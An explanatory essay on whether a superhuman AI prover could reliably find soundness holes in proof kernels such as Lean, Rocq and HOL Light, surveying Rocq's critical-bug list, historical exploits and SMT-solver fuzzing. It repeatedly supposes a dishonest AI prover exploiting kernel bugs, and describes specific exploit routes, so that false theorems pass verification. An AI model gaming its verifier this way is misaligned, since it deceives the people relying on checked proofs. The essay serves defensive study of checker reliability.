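# Whether Superhuman Search Would Reliably Find Soundness Holes in Small Proof Kernels

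## What a proof kernel is and what counts as a hole in one

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs written by people or AI systems. Rocq (Coq until 2025), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that programs meet their specifications. Each proof assistant contains a kernel, a comparatively small piece of code that alone determines whether a proof is accepted. The rest of the system helps users produce proofs that the kernel will accept.

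This arrangement matters most where nobody could read all the proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that settled 22,028,942 questions of the form "does this algebraic law imply that one?". Volunteers and automatic provers supplied the arguments, and Lean checked them. A soundness bug, a fault that makes a checker accept a proof of something false, would undermine such work. An AI prover far better than people at reading and attacking code might find one and use it. How likely that is depends on what a kernel does, where it can go wrong, and what counts as finding a bug.

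### From a written proof to a checked one

Users write in a different language from the kernel's. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's manual, a parser first turns the source file into a syntax tree, macro expansion then replaces shorthand with more basic syntax, and elaboration translates the result into a much simpler core language. Users can also call tactics during this process, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in its steps.

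Rocq and Lean treat a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a term (an expression) of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a proof `h` of "A and B" and returns its two halves in the opposite order, which Lean writes as `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. The kernel works out the term's type, which is the statement the term proves, and compares it with the statement the user claimed. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, describes this comparison as the step where a proof passes or fails.

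The kernel therefore rejects any bad term a tactic produces, however complicated or faulty the tactic is. The Rocq Prover reference manual concludes that users can install plugins with elaborate tactics without worrying about bugs in them. Lean's elaborator has its own type checker. Mario Carneiro, who wrote an independent checker for Lean, described the kernel in the Lean community's chat archive (2024) as a kind of backup plan in case the much larger elaborator has a bug.

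Kernels vary greatly in size, and even small ones are not trivial. Lean's kernel represents names, expressions and declarations, substitutes variables, infers types, simplifies expressions, tests whether two expressions are equal, and checks definitions of new types. It can also include fast arithmetic on large numbers. A prover trying to get a false theorem accepted could search for bugs in any of this code.

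### Two ways to protect the rules

Stanford LCF, Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, ran short of memory because it stored proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) recounts that dozens of researchers shared a computer with little more than a megabyte. In Edinburgh LCF, the successor, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. He made theorems an abstract data type, which means that other code can hold them and pass them around but cannot construct them directly. Only the axioms and inference rules can produce a theorem, so a program can obtain one only by performing a proof.

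In a system of this kind, the example above becomes a series of function calls. One call assumes "A and B" and returns a theorem that depends on that assumption. Two more extract B and A, a fourth joins them as "B and A", and a fifth turns the assumption into the left side of an implication. Afterwards, the system keeps only the result of the proof. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from this design.

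The other design keeps the low-level proof as an object after the proof assistant has checked it. This satisfies what Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small, independent program can check the proof. A reader who doubts the proof assistant can therefore write their own checker. Rocq and Lean work this way. Lean can export its terms to a file, which anyone can check with software that shares no code with Lean.

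*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) presents LCF's type of theorems and Coq's proof objects as two ways to ensure that only a small part of a large system needs examination. The two are less alike when the prover is hostile. A separate checker receives a file of data, whereas an LCF kernel normally runs in the same process as the proof-producing code and relies on the programming language's type system to stop that code from forging theorems. The language's compiler is then part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be trustworthy. Parsers, operating systems and hardware are also part of it, to a degree that depends on how the check is run.

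### Why one proof of False is enough

False is the proposition that has no proof. In Lean it is a type with no values, and from a value of it one may conclude anything, because an argument by cases has no cases to deal with. Suppose a prover has found a term, here `exploit`, that a faulty kernel accepts as a proof of False:

```
theorem hole : False := exploit
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := False.elim hole
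theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := anything (2 + 2 = 5)
```

Only the first line exploits the kernel bug. The second correctly uses the rule for False to prove every proposition P, and the third applies that result to one of them. A bug in an obscure part of the kernel is therefore as useful to a dishonest prover as a bug in arithmetic. A bug can also yield False indirectly. If the kernel accepts a proof of a statement that has an ordinary refutation, combining the two gives False.

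A completeness bug, by contrast, makes the checker reject a valid proof. This wastes the user's time but does not threaten soundness. Not every such rejection is a bug, because designers sometimes give up completeness on purpose to keep checking fast.

What counts as a hole also depends on what the user has allowed. A user who declares two contradictory axioms can derive False even though the kernel is working correctly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore says that if the operator permits only Lean's three standard axioms, the checker should not accept a proof of False from any input file. Similarly, Rocq has a switch that disables one of its safety checks, and a contradiction derived with that check off is not a kernel bug.

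### Where type theories need guarding

The rules of Rocq and Lean let users define new types and functions, and careless definitions can easily produce a contradiction. Four features matter most here.

An inductive type is a type defined by listing the ways to construct its values. The natural numbers have two: zero, and the successor of a number already built. The kernel has to forbid some definitions. docs.rs' *Module positivity*, the documentation of a Rust library, gives this one:

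```
Inductive Bad := Cons : (Bad -> False) -> Bad
```

Any value `b` of `Bad` contains a function from `Bad` to False, and applying that function to `b` gives a proof of False. This reasoning is itself a function from `Bad` to False, so `Cons` can pack it into a value of `Bad`. Applying the function to that value proves False without any assumptions. The positivity check rejects the definition because `Bad` occurs to the left of an arrow in the type of the constructor's argument. According to the Rocq Prover manual, the positivity condition "ensures the soundness of the inductive definition".

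Checking is harder when the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a constructor for expressions takes an array of expressions. For these nested inductive types, Lean's kernel makes specialised copies of the array and list types, checks them together with the original type, and translates the result back. The code for each translation must also be correct.

Recursive definitions, in which a function calls itself, need a termination check. Lean allows `unsafe def y : Nat := y`, which defines a number as itself, but only under the label `unsafe`, which keeps it out of proofs. With False in place of Nat, the same circular definition would prove False. Rocq's kernel applies a guard check, which requires each recursive call to take a structurally smaller argument. For example, the factorial of n + 1 may call the factorial of n. Lean's kernel instead generates a recursor, a built-in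 principle of recursion, for every inductive type, and Lean translates ordinary recursive definitions into recursors before they reach the kernel. An attack on how the kernel handles recursion would therefore target the guard check in Rocq and the code for recursors in Lean.

Universes are levels that stop a type from containing itself. Types have types too, and a type of all types that is a member of itself leads to a paradox related to Russell's. Lean has Sort 0 for propositions, Sort 1 for ordinary data types such as the natural numbers, and so on, with each Sort a member of the next. Levels may contain variables and expressions like max(u, v), so the kernel must determine whether one level is equal to or smaller than another for every value of the variables. Rocq records the ordering between levels in a graph, which must have no cycles according to *Calculus of Inductive Constructions*,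 a chapter of an older Coq manual.

Definitional equality is equality that the kernel establishes by computing. The expressions 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal, so "everything equals itself" is a complete proof of 2 + 2 = 4. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro calls the procedure for checking this the least "canonical" part of a type checker. It depends on shortcuts, stored results and rules of thumb about which definition to unfold first, because the worst case would otherwise take an astronomical amount of computation. If the procedure fails to recognise two equal expressions, the user loses a valid proof, but if it declares two unequal types equal, a proof of one statement can pass as a proof of the other.

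### Faults in the logic, in the code and outside the kernel

A checker can follow its rules correctly and still accept a false claim because one of the rules is wrong. *Keel* (2026) documents such a case in BCF, a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside an operating system. One of BCF's rewriting rules lacked a restriction, so it could produce a false equation when a product was too large for the available bits and wrapped around. A certificate could use that rule once, derive a contradiction in a few correct steps, and then refute any condition. Keel's developers noticed the error when they could not prove the rule sound, and they added the missing restriction.

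The soundness of Lean's logic is well supported but not settled. Carneiro proved the theory behind Lean 3 consistent relative to standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets. Lean 4 added features, including nested inductive types, that this proof does not directly cover, though later work covers some of them. No proof in Lean itself could settle the question, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a system from proving its own soundness unconditionally.

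An implementation fault occurs when code departs from rules that are themselves sound. Carneiro found one in Lean while trying to verify the functions that his checker uses. To save time, Lean stores summary data with each expression, including whether it contains variables, in a fixed number of bits. Carneiro checked what happens when this data overflows. The code tested for overflow, but the function it then called printed an error and continued with the value 0, which wrongly marked the expression as having no variables. If a universe level variable u is wrapped in the operation max(0, ·) about $2^{24}$ (16.8 million) times, the result still equals u, but Lean treated it as free of variables. From this one could derive that two different variables are equal, and then that Sort 0 equals Sort 1, which is a contradiction. Carneiro reported the bug, and the developers fixed it.

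Carneiro also describes a borderline case. Lean's kernel computes sums with fast native arithmetic without first checking that the library's definition of addition obeys the usual equations. He calls this technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean does not support. Whether this counts as a hole depends on who supplies the library, the person running the check or the prover.

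The most common worry outside the kernel is that a statement does not mean what its reader thinks. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that if a library defined multiplication incorrectly, a theorem about products would be formally valid but worthless. A hostile author can also redefine something deep in a library or use characters that look alike on the screen. For the purpose of choosing checks, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with deliberately misleading code. According to the manual, even the strictest procedure it recommends, which rechecks the proof outside the environment that built it, still assumes a sound logic, no bug common to all the checkers used, a correct theorem statement, and a sound sandbox and rechecking tool.

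The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second, independently written checker may well catch a coding slip such as the overflow, but if it implements the same logic, it will contain the same false rule. No kernel can detect that a true theorem doesn't state what the user intended.

### What it would mean to find holes reliably

$A_K(x)$ means that checker $K$ accepts input $x$ as a proof of False, with only the permitted axioms. A hole exists if $A_K(x)$ holds for some input $x$. One such input is enough to prove this, but no number of failed attacks can prove that there is no hole, because that claim covers infinitely many inputs. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the whole release history of Lean 3. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a bug that nobody found.

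Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, turn this asymmetry into a theorem about AI search. They model an attacker as a proposer that suggests candidates and a check that tests each one. If the search has a computable budget and the general problem is undecidable, it must return "nothing found" on infinitely many programs that do have an exploit, however good the proposer is. This limits what one can infer from a search that finds nothing. However, the theorem has little bearing on any particular kernel, because it concerns an infinite class of programs, and a single well-designed program may still have a proof of correctness.

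Their framework also shows why a hole's existence alone is a poor guide to danger. A search through every possible input will eventually find any hole, but it may take longer than any computer lasts. The more useful quantity is the probability that a given searcher $S$, with a budget $b$ of computing time and attempts, produces an $x$ for which $A_K(x)$ holds. This probability depends on the method as much as on the budget. A generator of small random terms would almost never stack 16.8 million operations, but a searcher that reads the source code and notices a 24-bit counter could write a short loop that does so to try to overflow it.

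An attacker can exploit a bug only by finding it between the release that introduces it and the release that removes it. The maintainers can run the same search on the same code, perhaps before release, and each hole they close is closed for everyone. But they have to find every hole within the attacker's reach, while the attacker needs only one, and each new feature may add more. A kernel can therefore contain bugs that a strong searcher would find within its budget and still be reasonably safe, provided the maintainers search first. Users who keep their proof objects can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel to see which fail, though this comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a false theorem.

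## Rocq's list of critical bugs and the record of other proof assistants

The Rocq team publishes a list of critical bugs found in its proof assistant since version 8.0, released in 2004. The copy of *critical-bugs.md* that shipped with Coq 8.20.0 in 2024 contains 49 fixed bugs, six open ones, and one that the developers fixed but doubt anyone could have exploited. Most entries give the component at fault, the versions affected, the finder, the fix, and how easily the developers think someone might trigger the bug by accident.

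The list includes proofs of False in the kernel, as well as faults in library axioms, in coqchk (a separate program that rechecks compiled proofs), and in the command that reports which axioms and disabled checks a theorem depends on. It is also incomplete. The developers mention further bugs in beta versions and old releases, and they never established how serious some of these were.

### Fixed bugs by year and component

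The developers give exact dates for some of the 49 fixes and only a version number for others. For those others, the breakdown below uses the release year of the first repaired version.

| Period | Fixed bugs | By year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | 4 | 2004: 1, 2007: 1, 2008: 2 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 2010: 1, 2011: 1, 2014: 4 |
| 2015–2019 | 17 | 2015: 4, 2016: 3, 2018: 4, 2019: 6 |
| 2020–2024 | 22 | 2020: 5, 2021: 5, 2022: 6, 2023: 2, 2024: 4 |

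The increase does not show that the kernel got worse. Rocq gained features over these years, including universe polymorphism, floating-point numbers and built-in arrays, and its developers changed how they kept records. In the Coq forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a developer who reviews kernel changes wrote that the team was "now trying to keep track" of soundness bugs the way others track security bugs. Earlier bugs are therefore more likely to be missing from the list.

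The next table sorts the same 49 bugs by component. The latent period runs from when the faulty code was added, or from the release of the earliest version known to be affected, until the fix, so several figures are underestimates.

| Component | Fixed bugs | Years latent, bug by bug |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive numbers and arrays | 11 | five under 1, then 2, 2, 4, 5, 9; one never reached a release |
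| Fast evaluation machines, other faults | 9 | two under 1, then 2, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 16 |
| Universes | 8 | one under 1, then 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 13, 14 |
| Modules | 6 | 4, 5, 5, 19; two of unknown age |
| Guard checker | 5 | 1, 2, 13, 14, 18 |
| Ordinary evaluation | 2 | one under 1, one at least 7 |
| Everything else | 8 | one under 1, then 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 8; one of unknown age |

Forty-five of the bugs reached a release and have a usable starting date. Ten of these lasted less than a year and eight lasted more than ten years. The median lifetime is just under four years and the mean is about 5.3 years.

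### What went wrong in the fast machines

The two largest groups both stem from compilers that were added to Rocq's trusted base for speed. When Rocq tests whether two terms are definitionally equal, it can evaluate them step by step or use one of two faster methods. Its virtual machine compiles the terms to bytecode, and its native compiler translates them to processor instructions by way of OCaml, the language in which most of Rocq is written.

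One bug in the native machine came from how it spelled names. It wrote the Greek letter α as `__U03b1_`, which a user could also choose as a name, so two definitions could end up as one in the compiled code. If one stood for True and the other for False, the machine treated them as equal, and Rocq accepted the trivial proof of True as a proof of False. Version 8.5 introduced the bug, and the developers fixed it in May 2016, about four months after the release.

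The virtual machine confused some constructors with others in types that had more than 256 constructors. Rocq can prove that different constructors are never equal, so a computation that makes two of them equal leads to a contradiction. The bug lasted eight years. Few people write a type with 257 constructors by hand, but a program that generates definitions easily could.

The survival of a third bug is harder to explain by a rare trigger. When the native machine tested whether two function types were equal, it compared the wrong components. The developers describe the risk as "systematic", yet the bug lasted nearly seven years, in every version from 8.5 to 8.16.0 built with native computation enabled. A bug can be easy to trigger and still survive if few people use the code and nobody checks its results against another method.

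Three bugs introduced in version 8.13, in the virtual machine's handling of floating-point numbers and arrays, allowed arbitrary code execution, meaning a suitable input could make the checking program run instructions of the attacker's choice. A hostile prover could then change what the program reports without having to prove a false theorem. Guillaume Melquiond found all three bugs within a year.

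Coqchk has neither fast machine, which protected it from most of these bugs. The developers list it as unaffected by 23 of the 49 critical bugs and affected by at least nine, including errors in universes and modules, where it shares code with the kernel. Running coqchk on a finished proof makes a user safer, but it protects least against bugs in the core of the type theory.

### Old bugs in the core

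Bugs in the guard checker typically go undetected longer than bugs in any other component. The oldest was a missing adjustment of variable numbers, which probably entered with version 5.10 in the mid-1990s. Bruno Barras found and fixed it in 2008.

The bug that lasted 18 years was of a different kind. The code worked as intended, and the developers hesitate to call the problem a bug. Rocq's library of sets assumed propositional extensionality, an axiom that makes two propositions equal if they imply each other. The guard checker accepted certain recursions that are harmless without this axiom, but with it, a proof could replace a proposition with an equivalent one inside such a recursion and make the recursion circular. The library was therefore inconsistent from version 6.1 until the team tightened the guard check in October 2014.

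Four entries come from template polymorphism, a feature that lets a single definition, such as that of lists, serve at many universe levels without the user having to write the levels down. The kernel must record every constraint between levels, and it missed some. Hugo Herbelin added the feature on 23 May 2006. The team fixed one bug in 2011, where the check missed two parameters at the same level, and another in 2014. In August 2019 it made a more general repair, after Gaëtan Gilbert had found other ways that constraints could go missing. Gilbert then found another way that this repair had not covered, and fixed it that November.

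After Gilbert's first report, Pierre-Marie Pédrot wrote an exploit for versions 8.5 to 8.9, Matthieu Sozeau produced variants that used other features, and Herbelin and Jason Gross added new tricks to make one of these work in version 8.4. They were doing directed search by hand, looking for other ways to reach a known weakness rather than waiting for a strange result to turn up in ordinary work. The developer on the Coq forum had also openly acknowledged the weakness, describing the module system as "fuzzy" and template polymorphism as "outright broken".

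### Who found the bugs

Four of Rocq's developers (Gilbert, Pédrot, Melquiond and Maxime Dénès) found 31 of the 49 fixed bugs, alone or with others. The entries seldom say how a bug was found, but those that do mostly describe someone following up a smaller oddity. Pédrot found one while investigating comparisons that failed when they should have succeeded. Sozeau found a hole in the guard checker while analysing another bug report. Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on a large library of formal mathematics and found that Rocq did not save some universe constraints to its compiled files.

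No entry mentions a published theorem that turned out to be false because of the bug. In more than a dozen cases, the developers note that accidental use is unlikely, for instance because the exploit needs a plugin or a very contrived definition. They were mainly thinking of honest users. They make this explicit in an entry on memory corruption, still open in 2024, where they put the risk of anything worse than a crash at almost nothing "outside a deliberate attack".

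Entries can stay open for a long time. One concerns definitions made with universe checking turned off. If such a definition passes through a certain feature of the module system, the Print Assumptions command fails to report the disabled check. VulnCheck's security advisory *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* still lists Rocq 9.2.0 as affected. Anyone who reads the list can exploit this fault without having to search for a new one, although coqchk rejects the resulting file.

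### Smaller kernels

The HOL proof assistants use a simpler logic than Rocq. Their kernels are much smaller and have no universe levels to compare and no guard checker. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) puts the HOL Light kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml. HOL Light's *fusion.ml* (2012), the file that contains the kernel, is 671 lines long, including comments and blank lines.

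Small kernels have had soundness bugs too. In 2007, Hasan Amjad asked on the HOL developers' mailing list how many had turned up in released versions during the previous decade. Konrad Slind remembered one from about 1990 or 1991, and a later one that a colleague named Bruno had found by reading the kernel's source closely while modifying it. Homeier (2007) added a bug that Ray Toal had found in 1994, in the rule that replaces a type variable in a theorem with a particular type. A note in the HOL88 source code dates the repair of this rule to 25 January 1994.

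Homeier recalled that the rule mishandled type variables in a theorem's assumptions and that Toal could prove "1 = 2" or something like it. For example, suppose the user starts with a trivial theorem: if any two elements of type A are equal, then any two elements of type A are equal. If the rule replaces A with the type of numbers in the conclusion but not in the assumption, the theorem becomes "if any two elements of A are equal, then any two numbers are equal." A is still a variable in the assumption, so the user can replace it with a type that has only one element, which makes the assumption true and proves 1 = 2.

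Isabelle's best-known inconsistency came from definitions. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later, which is convenient when one symbol has different meanings at different types. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that this freedom could produce a contradiction in three steps:

1. Declare a truth value `c` without defining it.
2. Define a type `T` whose elements are the values True and `c`.
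3. Define `c` as the statement that `T` has two different elements.

If `c` is true, then `T` contains only True, so it does not have two elements and `c` is false. If `c` is false, then `T` contains both True and False, so `c` is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check only followed references from one constant to another, so it missed the cycle through the type `T`. Isabelle's developers later extended the check to types.

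Isabelle's users disagreed about how serious this was. Kubota argued on their mailing list that it was a flaw in the logical kernel rather than the result of a trick with the programming language. He quoted Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's main developers, who had written that the problem "endangers the very core of what we are doing". Definitions are also the part that Harrison's 2006 verification of HOL Light left out. He proved a detailed model of the core correct, but the model did not include the mechanisms for defining new constants and types.

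HOL Light's known weaknesses lie mostly outside its logic. In January 2012, Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list how the soundness of different provers compared. Mark Adams, the author of a rival system called HOL Zero, replied that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some time made mistakes in substitution. He thought the remaining risk from such errors was small because people used these kernels so much. He was more concerned about OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. Programs could then alter OCaml strings in place, and the function `Obj.magic` lets them treat a value of one type as a value of another. Adams wrote that he could prove False in HOL Light in about five lines without leaving a trace in the system's state.

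Metamath is the simplest of these systems. Its logic consists of little more than substituting expressions for variables, and programmers have written complete verifiers for it in a few hundred lines. One programmer nevertheless reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of the major verifiers, and thought this was because few people use Metamath and even fewer read the verifiers' code.

| System | Size of kernel, in lines | Soundness faults on record | Where the count comes from |
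|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | about 18,000 | 49 fixed, 6 open in 2024 | the team's own list, which reaches beyond the kernel |
| Isabelle | a few thousand | the 2015 inconsistency; no full tally | papers and mailing lists |
| HOL88 to HOL4 | a few thousand | 3 | developers' memories in 2007 |
| HOL Light | 400 to 500 | no tally; loopholes through OCaml | mailing lists |
| Metamath verifiers | a few hundred each | faults in "a couple" of verifiers | one reader's report |

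Small kernels are probably safer, as the table suggests, because less code leaves less room for mistakes and one person can read all of it. But the table's counts were not made in the same way. The figure of 18,000 lines comes from a presentation quoted on the Coq forum, where the developer who replied said that parts of other directories also belong in the trusted base. Rocq's list also includes faults in coqchk and the standard library, while the figure for HOL depends on what a few people could remember. Three bugs in a few thousand lines is about one per thousand, and 49 in 18,000 is fewer than three per thousand, so the difference per line is much smaller than the totals suggest.

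The number of bugs found also depends on how many users a system has and what kind they are. Some bugs are found by accident when many people use many features. Others are found only when someone reads the code looking for an attack, and how often that happens depends on the system's reputation and on any reward. Adams offered $100 for each new vulnerability in HOL Zero and published every one found, including his own. A developer who publishes every bug will have a longer list than one who fixes bugs quietly. HOL Light's short record is better evidence than most because people have deliberately attacked it. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, describes it as having survived "particularly intense audits".

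### Accidents and attacks

In the same 2012 discussion, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Harrison took a similar view in a 2006 talk, saying that bugs in provers do happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results.

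Adams did not dispute the history, but he objected that the people writing proofs could change. If formal proof became a large business, he argued, companies would outsource it to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs. He compared his critics to people in the 1970s and 1980s who dismissed the danger of computer users exploiting security holes.

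Both positions fit the evidence in Rocq's list. An honest user trying to prove a true theorem has no reason to define a type with 257 constructors or to name something `__U03b1_`. A bug that needs such an input does almost no harm and stays unknown for years because nobody runs into it. Paulson's experience is therefore good evidence about proofs by people who want to be right. It has little bearing on a prover that gains from getting an invalid proof accepted, because that prover has reason to submit the contrived input.

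### How many bugs were latent at any one time

The list can also give a rough idea of how many bugs a release contains that nobody has found yet. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, relates the average number of items in a system, $L$, to the rate at which items leave it, $\lambda$, and the average time each one stays, $W$:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here the items are bugs, and a bug leaves when the developers fix it. Over a long period of $T$ years, they fix $\lambda T$ bugs, which were present for a total of $\lambda T W$ bug-years. Dividing by $T$ gives $\lambda W$, the average number of bugs present at one time. According to the presentation quoted on the Coq forum, the rate was one critical bug a year, so if each were latent for eight years, a typical release would contain about eight.

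The results below come from the list's figures. The last row counts only bugs in the core of the type checker: those in universes, modules, the guard checker and ordinary evaluation, plus three in the typing rules. Every row excludes the bug that never reached a release.

| Bugs included | Fixed per year | Mean years latent | Latent bugs at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2004–2024 | 2.29 | 5.3 | 12 |
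| All, 2018–2024 | 4.43 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Core only, 2004–2024 | 1.14 | 6.6 | 8 |

Counting the bugs in one release gives numbers of similar size. Version 8.5, from January 2016, contained at least 13 of the bugs that the team later fixed. Seven of these were in the core, and two more core bugs of unknown age were probably there too. The two calculations agree partly because they use the same entries. Still, the count shows that about ten serious bugs in a release is a realistic figure for Rocq at a time when mathematicians and engineers relied on it every day.

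The law assumes a steady state, with bugs arriving about as fast as they leave, but Rocq was not in one. Fixes became several times more frequent after 2014, and new features introduced bugs in batches, as in version 8.13. The calculation also treats the date of the fix as the date of discovery. Bugs that take long to find are under-represented, because one introduced in 2020 that takes 15 years to find will not appear in any list before 2035. This biases the mean latent period, and therefore the estimate, downwards.

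A more serious problem is that the estimate includes only bugs that someone eventually finds. Suppose the kernel also gains half a bug a year that ordinary use and occasional reading will never reveal. After 20 years it has ten such bugs. They never leave the queue, so they add nothing to $\lambda$ or to the measured $W$, and the list would be the same whether there were 100 of them or none. The 2026 bug hunts found at least one bug that the list had missed in this way. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists every earlier version as affected, so version 8.5 had one more core bug than the 2024 list implies.

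Whether a bug is found depends on who is looking. The rate of discovery in Rocq's list largely reflects how often four developers with other work to do noticed something odd and pursued it. A searcher that reads the whole kernel and tries every suspicious line would find the listed kinds of bug sooner, and some other kinds for the first time. If it finds more bugs in a few days than the old process found in a year, in a kernel that has had years of ordinary use, most of the extra bugs must already have been there. The number found in that first burst would then be a minimum for the number the record had missed.

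## Fuzzing SMT solvers, and how far random search reaches

SMT solvers offer an example of what a new kind of search can find in mature reasoning software. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether a formula about numbers, strings, arrays and similar objects can be true for some values of its variables. Z3 and CVC4, whose successor is cvc5, are among the most widely used. A program verifier might ask one of them whether any input makes a program read past the end of an array. The solver answers "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists and "unsat" if none does, in which case the verifier treats the program as proved safe.

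Around 2020, researchers began to find many bugs in these solvers by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Most of their papers use "soundness bug" for both a wrong "sat" and a wrong "unsat", but only a wrong "unsat" resembles a proof of False. A wrong "sat" is easier to catch because the solver normally supplies values for the variables, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula.

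### Three campaigns of 2020

A fuzzer needs a supply of formulas and some way to tell when the solver's answer is wrong. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) presents STORM, a tool that builds formulas known to be satisfiable. STORM takes an existing formula, picks values for its variables, and works out which parts are true under those values. It combines the parts with "and" and "not" into new assertions, and negates any that come out false. The chosen values then satisfy the whole new formula, so a solver that answers "unsat" must be wrong.

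One bug in an optional simplification step of Z3 needed only three assertions: "not B", "not (not A and B)", and "A". All three hold when A is true and B is false, yet Z3 returned "unsat". The middle assertion is redundant, but the bug disappeared when the formula was just "not B and A".

In tests of seven solvers, STORM found 29 confirmed bugs, all of them wrong "unsat" answers. Z3 and its variants had 23, Yices2 had four and MathSAT5 had two, while CVC4 and the other three solvers had none. Mansur and colleagues do not say how long the campaign ran. They also tested STORM on known bugs. Over three months, users had reported and developers had fixed 21 wrong "unsat" bugs in three of the solvers, and STORM reproduced six of them.

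Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, also generate formulas with known answers, but by joining two formulas into one. Their example starts with these two:

$$\varphi_1 = (x > 0) \land (x > 1) \qquad \varphi_2 = (y < 0) \land (y < 1)$$

Both are satisfiable, for instance with $x = 2$ and $y = -1$. The method introduces a new variable $z$ to stand for $x + y$, so that $x$ equals $z - y$ and $y$ equals $z - x$. It then replaces some occurrences of $x$ and $y$ with these expressions, here the second $x$ and the first $y$:

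$$\varphi = (x > 0) \land (z - y > 1) \land (z - x < 0) \land (y < 1)$$

With $x = 2$, $y = -1$ and $z = 1$, the four conditions become $2 > 0$, $2 > 1$, $-1 < 0$ and $-1 < 1$, so the fused formula is satisfiable too. It doesn't state that $z = x + y$, but leaving $z$ free can only add solutions. When the two original formulas are unsatisfiable, extra solutions would make the known answer wrong, so the method joins the formulas with "or" and adds the equation for $z$ as a condition.

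Fusion makes the problem harder for the solver because the two halves share variables. The tool YinYang once fused a formula that required $x = -1$ with one that required $y = -1$, using $z = x \cdot y$. CVC4 returned "unsat" although $x = y = -1$ and $z = 1$ is a solution. In four months YinYang found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 29 soundness bugs.

The simplest method found the most bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020), by the same three researchers, describes OpFuzz, a 212-line Python program. OpFuzz replaces an operator in an existing formula with another that takes the same types of argument, such as ">" with "=". It has no correct answer to check against, so it runs two solvers on the new formula and compares their results.

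Two such replacements produced a formula that requires $2a/a$ and $a/a$ both to equal 1. The SMT language lets division by zero take any value. With $a = 0$, both fractions are 0/0, which the solver may set to 1. The formula is therefore satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsat".

| Tool | Length of campaign | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | not stated | 29 | 29, all wrong "unsat" |
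| YinYang | four months | 45 | 29 |
| OpFuzz | one year, from September 2019 | 819 | 184 |

OpFuzz found 184 soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4. Winterer and colleagues report that before these campaigns, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 from April 2015 to October 2019, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 from July 2010 to October 2019. That is at most about 33 a year for Z3 and five or six for CVC4. OpFuzz therefore found soundness bugs in both solvers about five times as fast as people had before.

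Some of these bugs were recent, since the researchers tested development versions. Of the 184 bugs, 59 needed options that users have to switch on. About a third of Z3's soundness bugs were in its reasoning about strings, and nearly a third were in arithmetic with products of variables. Bugs in simple linear arithmetic were much rarer.

OpFuzz reached hardly any new code. A sample of 1,000 existing formulas covered 33.2% of Z3's lines, and OpFuzz's variations on them raised this to 33.5%. The existing tests had already run most of the code that OpFuzz exercised, but with combinations of values that did not expose the bugs. A kernel could have bugs of the same kind even if its tests run every line.

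### Fuzzers that use language models

Later fuzzers kept finding bugs after the first ones had run for years. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, systematically listed formulas from a grammar and found 102 more bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 84 of which the developers confirmed. *SMT Solver Validation Empowered by Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) describes LaST, which used a retrained language model to write test formulas and found 65 bugs in three solvers.

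Language models that write formulas directly are slow, and about half of what they write is invalid. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) instead had GPT-4 write programs that generate formulas. The model read the documentation for each kind of object the solvers support, wrote a grammar, and turned it into a Python generator. If any of 20 sample outputs caused an error, the model received the error message and corrected the generator, for up to ten rounds. The fuzzer then ran without the model. It took formulas that had triggered bugs in the past and replaced some of their parts with newly generated ones.

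About ten million tests produced 727 formulas that triggered a bug. After removing duplicates, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs, and the developers confirmed 43. Only four of the 45 were soundness bugs, about one for every 2.5 million tests, and most of the others were crashes. Eleven involved new or solver-specific features, which the earlier fuzzers could not generate. Most of the bugs existed only in development versions, but three in Z3 had been there for more than six years.

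Sun and colleagues also ran their tool and six older fuzzers for 24 hours each on recent releases. None of the older fuzzers found more than three known bugs. Each tool's code coverage levelled off after about 20 hours, in most cases at less than half of the solver's code. Repeating one method on the same program evidently brings diminishing returns, and new bugs come from new features or new ways of generating inputs.

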